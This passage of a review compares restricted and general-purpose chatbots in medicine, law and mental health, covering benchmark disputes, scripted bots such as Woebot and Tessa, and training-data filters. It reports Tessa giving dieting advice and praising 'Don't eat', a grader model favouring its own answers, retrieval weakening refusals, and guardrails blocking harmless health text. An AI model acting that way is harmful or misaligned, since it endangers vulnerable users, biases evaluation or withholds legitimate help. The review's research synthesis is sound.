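OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. That seems a little generous, since some of its answers left out safety advice, which is more than a communication problem. Clinicians could add a note when they gave a low score, and the team later sorted these notes by type of error. Twelve of the errors in OpenEvidence's answers were omissions that mattered for safety, compared with two to four for each general-purpose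 model. These counts are only a hint, because the notes were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards.

### The dispute over the NYU study

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract it and apologise. Its main scientific complaint was that general-purpose models may have trained on the answers to MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. It also said HealthBench rewards arbitrary points of style. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, told Palmer that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

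These are fair criticisms of the two public benchmarks. Vishwanath and colleagues accepted much of the criticism during peer review and called the clinicians' ratings of real questions their primary evidence. Those questions were private, so nobody could have trained on them, but outsiders cannot check them either, apart from some published examples. OpenEvidence complained that the team had not explained how it selected the questions, and UpToDate called the sample non-reproducible.

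OpenEvidence's criticism of benchmarks is less convincing because the company also advertises with them. Kucharski points out that in 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In July 2026 its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that researchers who wanted access to the product should not use multiple-choice benchmarks. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that by September the company was promoting another perfect score, this time on MedQA itself.

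The company also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to OpenEvidence's software to power a competing in-house product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and the hospital required. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), which reports both positions, adds that the team first submitted the study on December 1, 2025. The submission date alone does not settle the matter. A hospital building its own clinical model has some interest in how the commercial ones perform, but that would not explain why twelve blinded clinicians all preferred the same group of answers.

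Timing also weakens the comparison on the public benchmarks. The team had no programmatic access to the clinical tools, so it typed every question into them by hand. It collected OpenEvidence's benchmark answers in September 2025 but those of the general-purpose models in February 2026, and these products can change a lot in five months. All the systems answered the real questions in February, which is another reason to give those more weight.

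### OpenEvidence ahead

Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a comparison, which they released less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. A language model lightly reworded the questions before they were used.

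In all, 149 practising physicians took part, each with questions from their own specialty. They saw two anonymous answers side by side and chose the better one, or a tie, for accuracy and four other qualities. The researchers summarised these choices as a win difference,

$$\Delta=\frac{W-L}{N}$$

where $W$ is the number of comparisons a system won, $L$ the number it lost and $N$ the total, including ties. A system that won 45 of 100 comparisons, lost 20 and tied 35 would have a win difference of 25 points. These are the main results, from physicians who saw the answers without citations:

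| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence also led on the fifth quality, how easy an answer was to verify. Many of its wins were slight, and its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points when the researchers counted only answers that a physician called much better.

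OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for this study, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. However, none of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. The team has also published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can repeat the analysis, which is not possible for the NYU study.

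Physicians without an OpenEvidence account still preferred it on accuracy by 22.6 points, so existing users recognising and favouring its style does not fully explain its lead. Longer answers tended to win, and GPT-5.5's were usually the shorter of the two, which may explain some of its poor results. But OpenEvidence still led in comparisons where its own answer was shorter.

Other weaknesses in the evaluation are harder to dismiss. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed (1.2%) completed it. Half of the ratings, each covering five separate judgements, took about two minutes or less. There was no answer key, so a physician who did not know the apixaban rule might well have preferred a confident, well-organised answer with the wrong dose. Source quality received the highest score, but the physicians couldn't see the sources, so that score probably partly reflects how authoritative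 the writing sounded.

### What could explain the clash

Each study took its real questions from users of one of the two kinds of tool being compared. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research centre and took no part in either study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors also choose a tool for what it does well, questions from users of NYU's GPT would favour general-purpose models, and questions from OpenEvidence users would favour OpenEvidence.

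Palmer also reports that the NYU questions were short and those in Feng's study far longer. This difference may explain less than it seems to, because Feng and colleagues printed a random sample of 20 questions, and every one is a single sentence. One reads, in full, "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

The choice of questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench and got opposite results on them. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general-purpose model on HealthBench. In Feng's study, which used a different sample of 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points.

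At NYU, AI models marked HealthBench answers against checklists, whereas Feng's physicians chose between two answers. An answer can lose marks on a checklist for leaving out an item that no doctor would care about. AI graders also have biases. When Feng and colleagues gave the physicians' task to the three general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the AI graders generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so a general bias against it is a poor explanation for its low HealthBench score at NYU.

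Differences between product versions may matter at least as much. NYU's HealthBench test and Feng's study used versions of OpenEvidence about nine months apart, and two of the three general-purpose models had also changed.

The NYU team copied OpenEvidence's answers from a web browser. Feng's team received them directly from OpenEvidence's software, to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that copying can cause, and displayed all the answers in the same format. Clarity was OpenEvidence's weakest point at NYU, yet Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who spoke to Spichak, prefers OpenEvidence partly because of its layout. It's quite possible that some of that layout was lost in the copying. The NYU team argued against standardising the format because layout is part of what a doctor uses, but that argument holds only if the graders saw the layout that a doctor would see.

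The ranking seems to depend on who asks the questions, who grades the answers and the month of the test. A hospital would learn more by testing the current products on its own doctors' questions than by deciding which study to believe.

### Separating the library from the product

Neither study isolates the effect of restricting a chatbot's sources. Both teams switched on web search for the general-purpose models, so they were comparing a chosen library with the open web. The products also differ in their underlying models, instructions and later training, and the makers of the clinical tools keep most of these details secret. OpenEvidence could therefore win because of better instructions rather than a better library, or lose even though its library improved a weaker model's answers.

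The same is true of companies' own tests and of Wu and colleagues' NOHARM cases, in which clinical tools risked severe harm less often than general-purpose models. Wolters Kluwer's *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care* describes a test of UpToDate Expert AI on 1,669 questions, in which two general-purpose models had omission rates 15% higher. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate Expert AI, and the test compares whole products.

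To measure the library's effect, researchers have to run the same model with and without it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* did this and found that ordinary retrieval made the answers less factual and less complete. After the researchers improved the search and the selection of evidence, all nine models were more accurate on question-answering tests than with ordinary retrieval. The benefit over using no library varied, and it was generally smaller for models that performed better on their own.

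Some simple arithmetic shows why a library can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Let $h$ be the chance that a relevant passage reaches the model, $r$ the chance of a correct answer when it does, and $m$ the chance of a correct answer when only irrelevant passages arrive. Then

$$P(\text{correct})=h\,r+(1-h)\,m$$

Suppose that the search succeeds for two-thirds of questions, that any model then answers 95% correctly, and that irrelevant passages make a model somewhat worse than it would be alone. (Only the two-thirds resembles a measured figure.)

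| | Correct without a library | Correct with irrelevant passages | Correct overall with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Stronger model | 92% | 80% | 90% |

The library raises the weaker model's accuracy by 20 points but lowers the stronger model's by 2. If a better search succeeded for 95% of questions, the stronger model would reach 94% with the library, which is higher than it scores alone. So as general-purpose models improve, the search of a medical library has to improve too, or the library will make their answers less accurate. A library can still be useful because it can include recent guidelines that no model has trained on, and because a doctor can check a citation.

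### Law and government

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools that retrieve from their publishers' own databases on just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its citation did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a library. The libraries probably helped, but hallucinations were still common, even though one vendor had advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

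Legal databases keep court decisions that later courts have overruled, a problem that drug labels mostly avoid. A passage from an overruled decision may match the question perfectly, so a tool must also retrieve the later case and identify how it affects the earlier one. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when an old guideline stays in the library beside its replacement.

As in medicine, the advantage of specialized legal research tools over general-purpose models seems to have shrunk. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of three newer legal research products and ChatGPT with web search. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers who answered the same questions scored 69%. The test did not include the tools from the Stanford study, so it doesn't show whether they have improved.

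Government services have a strong reason to restrict a chatbot to official pages, since people will treat its answers as official. The UK's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer from the government's own website. In its first pilot, whose results were published in January 2024, nearly 70% of the users surveyed found the answers useful, but the service concluded that they were not yet accurate enough for a government site. It also found that some users overlooked the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A trusted library can therefore make a wrong answer more dangerous, because readers have less reason to check it.

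### Whether retrieval weakens refusals

A library might also affect how a model responds to requests it should refuse. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared 11 models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make them less safe. A safe model could give unsafe answers even when it received only safe documents.

Even a good library can lead to harmful answers. A toxicology reference is a good source, for example, but a poisoner could use it too. The model is instructed to answer from the library's passages, and it may do so where it would otherwise have declined. Filtering the training data would not prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use facts from a passage in the prompt.

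But *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) suggests that the passages may matter less for their information than for their length and vocabulary. A long context full of words related to the harmful request could make the conversation unlike those in which the model learned to refuse. The benchmark includes a condition with randomly chosen documents on safe topics, which helps to separate these causes. If these documents also weaken refusals, the facts in the library cannot be the whole problem. The paper also examines whether automatic safety graders agree with one another, and notes that some models may look safe only because they are bad at extracting information from a document, in which case a more capable model could be less safe with the same library.

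Developers may not catch these harmful answers with the usual safety tests. An and colleagues also tried existing methods for provoking harmful answers and found them less effective on models with retrieval than on models without it. A chatbot that resists those attacks could still give a harmful answer to a plainly worded question once its library is connected, so developers have to test refusals on the finished product, with its real documents.

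## Chatbots that send only replies written in advance

With a scripted or rule-based chatbot, people write every reply before anyone uses it, and the software only chooses which one to send, whereas a chatbot with a library still composes its own sentences. The best-known scripted chatbot is Woebot, which started on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and taught CBT techniques in short conversations.

### How Woebot chose a reply

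Woebot Health said that its writers composed every line its chatbot, Woebot, could send, and that its clinicians reviewed them all. The lines formed a large decision tree modelled on how clinicians approach a problem. Classifiers trained on labelled messages helped decide which branch to follow.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, describe the steps in a version for low mood and anxiety. Suppose a user types that they have to give a talk tomorrow and feel sick about it:

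1. A classifier checks the message for signs that the user may harm themselves or someone else. If it finds any, Woebot offers a list of helplines.
2. The software judges whether the user's mood is good or bad. A user in a good mood would go to a gratitude exercise.
3. This user's mood is bad, so Woebot asks about the problem, sorts the answer into a category such as stress at work, and checks with the user that it has understood.
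4. If the user says yes, Woebot starts an exercise. The user writes down a negative thought, such as "I'll freeze in front of everyone", looks for what is distorted in it, and writes a fairer one.

At the third step, the software might choose a line about physical illness because the message contains the word "sick". Asking for confirmation limits the harm from such mistakes because the user can say no.

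### Misread messages

Tessa is a scripted chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tessa's development team reviewed up to 52,129 messages from 2,409 users. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, was one of the researchers.

Many exchanges went well. In one, Tessa sent a question about what users could tell themselves to avoid harmful comparisons, and a user suggested focusing on the good things they had in common with others. Tessa's reply encouraged the user to keep challenging such comparisons.

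Tessa asked another user how they would handle negative talk about bodies. The user planned to move on and recognise that "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" triggered a crisis module, and Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts. The user said no, but the conversation looped until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good.

Tessa sometimes sent the same praise regardless of what the user wrote. When it asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back for their hard work. The team changed the line to thank users for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer praised the plan, but it still didn't address a user's intention not to eat.

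Writers can't foresee many of the conversations in which their replies will appear. If each message can lead to one of three replies, ten exchanges can follow 59,049 different paths.

### What fixed replies rule out

A scripted chatbot cannot make up a drug dose, and users cannot persuade it to write something new. *Self-initiated humour protocol*, a 2025 pilot study, describes its own scripted chatbot as guaranteed to be non-toxic and free of invented facts. That guarantee holds only if the script is harmless and accurate, and it covers each reply only in isolation. A clinician who reviewed only the list of replies would probably approve "Pat yourself on the back", which is harmless by itself but harmful when it follows "Don't eat".

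Chatbots that send only prewritten replies can still miss a crisis. Woebot's developers told the people labelling its training data to look for "clear intent" to do harm or a recent act, so a message such as "everyone would be better off without me" might not qualify.

Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 messages come from people in immediate danger, and that a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would catch 45 of them, miss 5 and raise about 500 false alarms. The developer could try to catch the other five by making the classifier more sensitive, but more users would then get interruptions like Tessa's.

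### Evidence from trials

The first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot tested Woebot on college students for two weeks. According to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, depression fell more among Woebot users than among students who received only information, with an effect size of about 0.44. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

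An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in units of the normal spread of scores, so that researchers can combine trials with different questionnaires. One common version is Hedges' $g$:

$$g=J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{chatbot}}-\bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Each $\bar{x}$ is a group's average improvement, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores across both groups, and $J$ is a small correction for trials with few participants. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

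Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, combined 15 studies in this way. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Symptoms | Scripted chatbots | Chatbots using large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

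Only the effect of scripted chatbots on depression was statistically significant, and it was small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of a scripted chatbot would do better than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 57% of the time. Scripted chatbots did not do significantly better than self-help reading.

The generative chatbots have higher averages, but the intervals are so wide that these chatbots could be much better than scripted ones or have no benefit. The comparison is also between separate trials with different participants, control groups and durations, so it can't show which kind of chatbot works better.

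On average, 15% of participants dropped out, though one study lost 72%. Most of the studies lasted between a week and a month, which may be too short to show an effect. The effect size of scripted chatbots on depression was 0.04 in studies of under four weeks and 0.38 in those of four to eight weeks.

Other reviews are inconclusive. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from November 2026, found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, found that some reviews report a benefit for anxiety and others do not. Many of these reviews overlap heavily, so their agreement about depression is weaker evidence than it seems.

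*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) tested Tessa in a trial that followed people for longer than most. It randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more in the chatbot group, with an effect size of 0.20 after three months and 0.19 after six. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

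The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group. For example, if 90% of the waiting-list group had remained free of one, about 95% of the chatbot group would have. That is a worthwhile benefit from a cheap program, though it is easier to do better than a waiting list than to do better than another treatment.

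### A direct comparison

In October 2023, Campellone and colleagues, all at Woebot Health, randomly assigned 79 adults to the scripted version of Woebot and 81 to a version in which an OpenAI language model wrote some of the replies. Both versions had the same few exercises.

Users confirmed that the generative version had described their problem correctly in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the scripted version. But users of the two versions were about equally satisfied and felt about as close a bond with the chatbot, and those with the scripted version exchanged more messages (an average of 342, against 267). Only 34% of them guessed correctly which version they had.

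The trial is good evidence that a scripted chatbot misreads people more often, but it did not measure whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved. It lasted two weeks with no follow-up, was too small to test for differences between the groups, and excluded people who had a plan or intention to kill themselves. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT both reduced depressive symptoms compared with no chatbot, but neither was scripted, so that trial doesn't show how much misreading affects recovery either.

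### How Tessa began giving diet advice

Tessa's scripts came from Student Bodies, an online prevention program that worked better when a human moderator guided the users. Moderators cost money, so the researchers rewrote the program as eight conversations for a chatbot. X2AI, a company later known as Cass, supplied the software.

Tessa's software also included a classifier that judged whether a message was positive or negative. The classifier chose between fixed replies and didn't write new ones, and Chan and colleagues used it to reduce the number of inappropriate replies. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it had this classifier, and cites its inappropriate replies as evidence, but that seems mistaken.

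In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its telephone helpline and promoting the chatbot Tessa. As late as May 26, Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa had a limited number of programmed responses.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa around that time. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that it told her to aim to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than her body used. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and less than a day later, on May 30, the charity announced it had taken Tessa down.

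The parties disagree about who knew that Tessa could write its own answers:

- Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the company had added a generative question-and-answer feature in a "systems upgrade" in 2022, and that NEDA's contract covered this.
- Liz Thompson, the head of NEDA, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming".
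- Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that wrote the scripts, said that by design Tessa could not go off the rails. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft told WMAR that the diet advice seemed to be AI-generated and was not part of the original program.

*Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar, 2023) gives only NEDA's version. The contract would probably settle the question, but none of these accounts quotes it.

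The head of another eating disorder charity had already reported in October 2022 that Tessa had recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. Rauws said this text was scripted, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the research team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had complained earlier in 2023 about an answer from the generative feature. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant.

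### Checking the chatbot after every update

The women in the trial's chatbot group used a version of Tessa that could not compose its own replies, so the results don't apply to the version Maxwell used. Both versions had the same name and purpose. The researchers who knew the scripts best did not control the software.

In January 2020, Tessa's developers made a small change, adding a reminder for people who had not entered their study ID. Afterwards, some users could not make Tessa stop messaging them, even by typing "STOP". Chan and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers keep reviewing conversations even after a program is final, because any change can introduce new faults. Reviewing Tessa's conversations had taken no more than 60 hours over six months.

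It is also unusually easy to check whether a scripted chatbot has stayed within its scope. A program can compare every outgoing message with the approved list, allowing for details such as the user's name, and flag any that aren't on it. This would have caught Tessa's new feature the first time it answered anyone. But it would not have caught the advice about snacks if that was in the script, so somebody still has to read the conversations.

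### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health announced in April 2025 that it would retire its app on June 30 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). Meeting them had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. Darcy told STAT that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (*Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

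The company had earlier argued for scripts and regulation. After ChatGPT appeared, it wrote that large language models were "not yet ready for use in mental healthcare", and that faster technological progress would "require accelerations in regulatory oversight". Two years later, it gave up its main product, partly because regulation had not kept pace with the technology. The nine people who remained began work on a new product that would avoid FDA oversight.

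*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, from October 2026, also presents the closure as a sign that people prefer more adaptive chatbots. That is plausible, but Darcy attributed the closure to regulation and cost, not to a failure of the scripts. The closure is therefore poor evidence that scripted replies don't work.

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that used a large language model to treat depression. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) says the committee made recommendations on the evidence needed before approval and on monitoring afterwards. The recommendations were the kind of guidance Darcy had said was missing, but they came more than four months after the app closed.

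### Combining scripts with language models

A developer can use a language model to interpret the user's message but let it return only the number of an approved reply. The chatbot still can't compose bad advice, and it should misread people less often. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in young people, offers some indirect support. Chatbots that search for the best match among stored replies had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression, ahead of those that follow simpler rules, although they did not necessarily use language models.

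Woebot's generative version let the model write replies, but only at certain points in the conversation. Messages that suggested a crisis never reached the model, and a second classifier blocked off-topic messages. The software also checked each reply for banned words and harmful content before sending it. The researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis or broke their other rules.

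Even if the replies were independent of one another, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 700. The rules also didn't cover everything. When a user wrote only that they felt hungover, the model replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Woebot's writers would be very unlikely to put that in a script for someone with a drinking problem.

Wysa, another well-known therapy chatbot, began with scripts and now describes itself as using "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework". This could mean that the model writes the sentences users read or that it only helps to choose them. A clinic would need to know which before relying on Wysa's earlier results, such as the lower depression scores that *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) mentions.

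Developers can also give a language model the script as instructions and let the model write the replies. *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (2024) proposes a design in which therapists write the script in ordinary language instead of code, and rules constrain the model to follow it.

Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, tested a similar idea with chatbots that encouraged people to exercise. Fifteen people with degrees in psychology wrote the scripts. Then 43 participants tried four chatbots and rated them from 1 to 5, including on how well they followed motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change:

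| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Empathy | Motivational interviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script only | 99% | 2.53 | 3.13 |
| Language model without the script | 13% | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the script | 70% | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| Language model with the script in its prompt | 96% | 3.07 | 3.74 |

The chatbot with the script in its prompt asked nearly all of the experts' questions and got the best ratings. Fine-tuning worked less well, perhaps because the model had trouble when people said things not in the script. But participants gave the same score for motivational interviewing to a chatbot that asked 99% of the experts' questions and an unscripted one that asked 13%. Either the unscripted chatbot asked good questions of its own, or people without training can't easily tell whether a chatbot is following a method.

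In a second study, 21 people used the chatbots over ten days. A version that needed less than 40% of the scripted text worked about as well as one with the full script. This would save experts a lot of writing, but the model would then write more of what users read. A study of 21 people is far too small to show how often the model would write something dangerous.

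## What restricted chatbots leave out

Woebot's users could only receive replies its writers had thought of. Other ways of narrowing a chatbot's data also remove things some people need. The loss can begin in the training corpus, where few people would notice it because the finished model comes with no list of the pages left out. Much later, the chatbot may misread a user's message, omit a warning or refuse to answer as a result.

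### Whose text filters remove

The makers of C4, a filtered web corpus, dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words originally used to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the corpus with and without this step, using a classifier to sort pages by dialect. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

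The list removed much text that was not pornography. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read some of these pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

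The dialect figures are less certain than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the same classifier assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 23% to 45% of the pages, depending on the classifier's confidence. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so some of the 42% was probably junk. Even so, most of the 16 filters Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American English, particularly in song lyrics and social media posts.

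Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that the same bias can make a model worse at handling text by or about minority groups. They applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss and rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On harmless tweets, one method, a form of steering, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The treated models also tended to change the subject when continuing a tweet in African American English.

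The cause is in the labelled examples that all four methods use. People who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic. Much online abuse also targets minorities, so a classifier learns to treat a minority group's name as a sign of abuse.

Developers publish less about their filters than they used to, so it is hard to tell how far they have fixed this. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports and found that recent ones mostly describe filtering in general terms. They then ran seven filters on five samples of web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each would remove. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The classifier used for the Dolma corpus removed 0.9% and 0.3%. These losses are small, and pornographic actors account for some of the difference between women and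 men.

Quality filters removed far more, between 11% and 45% of mentions, and removed more mentions of men than of women. They were also poor at removing harmful text. A filter that favours pages resembling Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 85% of all sentences.

An audit from June 2026 added guardrails, which are classifiers that check messages or replies while people use a chatbot. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 100,000 web pages. The table gives the share of sentences that a system flagged, by whom the sentence mentioned:

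| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list (filter) | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high because every sentence compared here had already triggered at least one of the four filters, so they do not describe ordinary web text. The differences between groups are still a concern. The three guardrails come from separate organisations with different definitions of harm, yet all of them flagged the same groups more often. If a filter removes some of the text about a subject from the training data, a guardrail may then also block that subject when a user raises it. One filter, a list of slurs, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less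 often than those about cisgender people because it contains no terms specific to transgender people.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these figures may exaggerate how often the systems are wrong.

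### Useful text that looks harmful

Filters are particularly unreliable for sexual health, self-harm and abuse, because helpful and harmful pages on these subjects share many words. A page about contraception needs the word "sex", which is on C4's list of blocked words. A page that helps a child describe abuse has to name body parts.

One sentence in the 2026 audit described examining a wart by scraping off a little rough skin. Dolma's classifier flagged it, and Qwen3Guard marked it as controversial under "unethical acts". One of the students wanted to keep it because removing it would deprive people with warts of health information. Large language models make such mistakes too, as GPT-4 Omni did with self-harm pages in Mendu and colleagues' test.

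None of these studies trained a chatbot on the filtered text and then asked it about sexual health or abuse, so the size of the effect on answers is unknown. The way pretraining works suggests that filtering could make answers coy or moralising as well as incomplete. Suppose a word list removes most of the frank pages written by clinics but few of the coy or moralising ones, which avoid the listed words. The coy and moralising pages then make up a larger share of the remaining text, and the model learns to answer in the same style. Removing all text about harm is not a solution either, because the models in MedSafetyWorld also lost much of their accuracy on harmless questions when this was done.

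Guardrails can let harmful content through and also block acceptable content. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails on 258 counselling transcripts, 154 of good quality and 104 of poor quality. OpenAI's system flagged 2% of the transcripts, Google's 1% and Meta's Llama Guard 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category for medical, legal and financial guidance. Counsellors often give advice, so this guardrail might stop a chatbot from doing ordinary counselling.

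Yet Llama Guard missed about two-thirds of the counselling that the researchers had labelled as harmful, and the other two missed more than 90%. Only one person labelled most of the transcripts, and another reader might have set a different threshold for harm. Even so, all three missed too much for a clinic to rely on any of them as its main protection.

### Counting what an answer omits

What restricted chatbots leave out is easier to measure in their answers than in their data, if someone has written down what a good answer should contain. Wu and colleagues did this for the cases in their NOHARM test. Three physicians, from a panel of 29 that included 23 specialists, rated each possible action from 1 to 9. A chatbot was expected to recommend anything rated 7 or above and avoid anything rated 3 or below. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

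In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma has had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wants to continue treatment. A good reply recommends cancelling the next dose, involving the oncologist and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. A weaker reply from an older Google model recommended going ahead with the infusion, with extra medicines and a slower drip, which is an error of commission. A chatbot that wrote only "please consult a specialist" would avoid this error, but it would not tell the doctor to cancel the dose.

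NOHARM combines the two kinds of error in one score. Precision, $P$, is the share of a chatbot's recommendations that are appropriate. Recall, $R$, is the share of all appropriate actions that it recommends. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose that a case calls for ten actions of equal importance:

| Invented reply | Appropriate recommendations | Harmful recommendations | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
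|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Full | 8 | 1 | 89% | 80% | 0.84 |

A benchmark that counts only dangerous statements would score the cautious reply higher, and it would give a perfect score to a chatbot that never answered. In NOHARM, however, doing nothing was riskier than following the advice of any of the systems.

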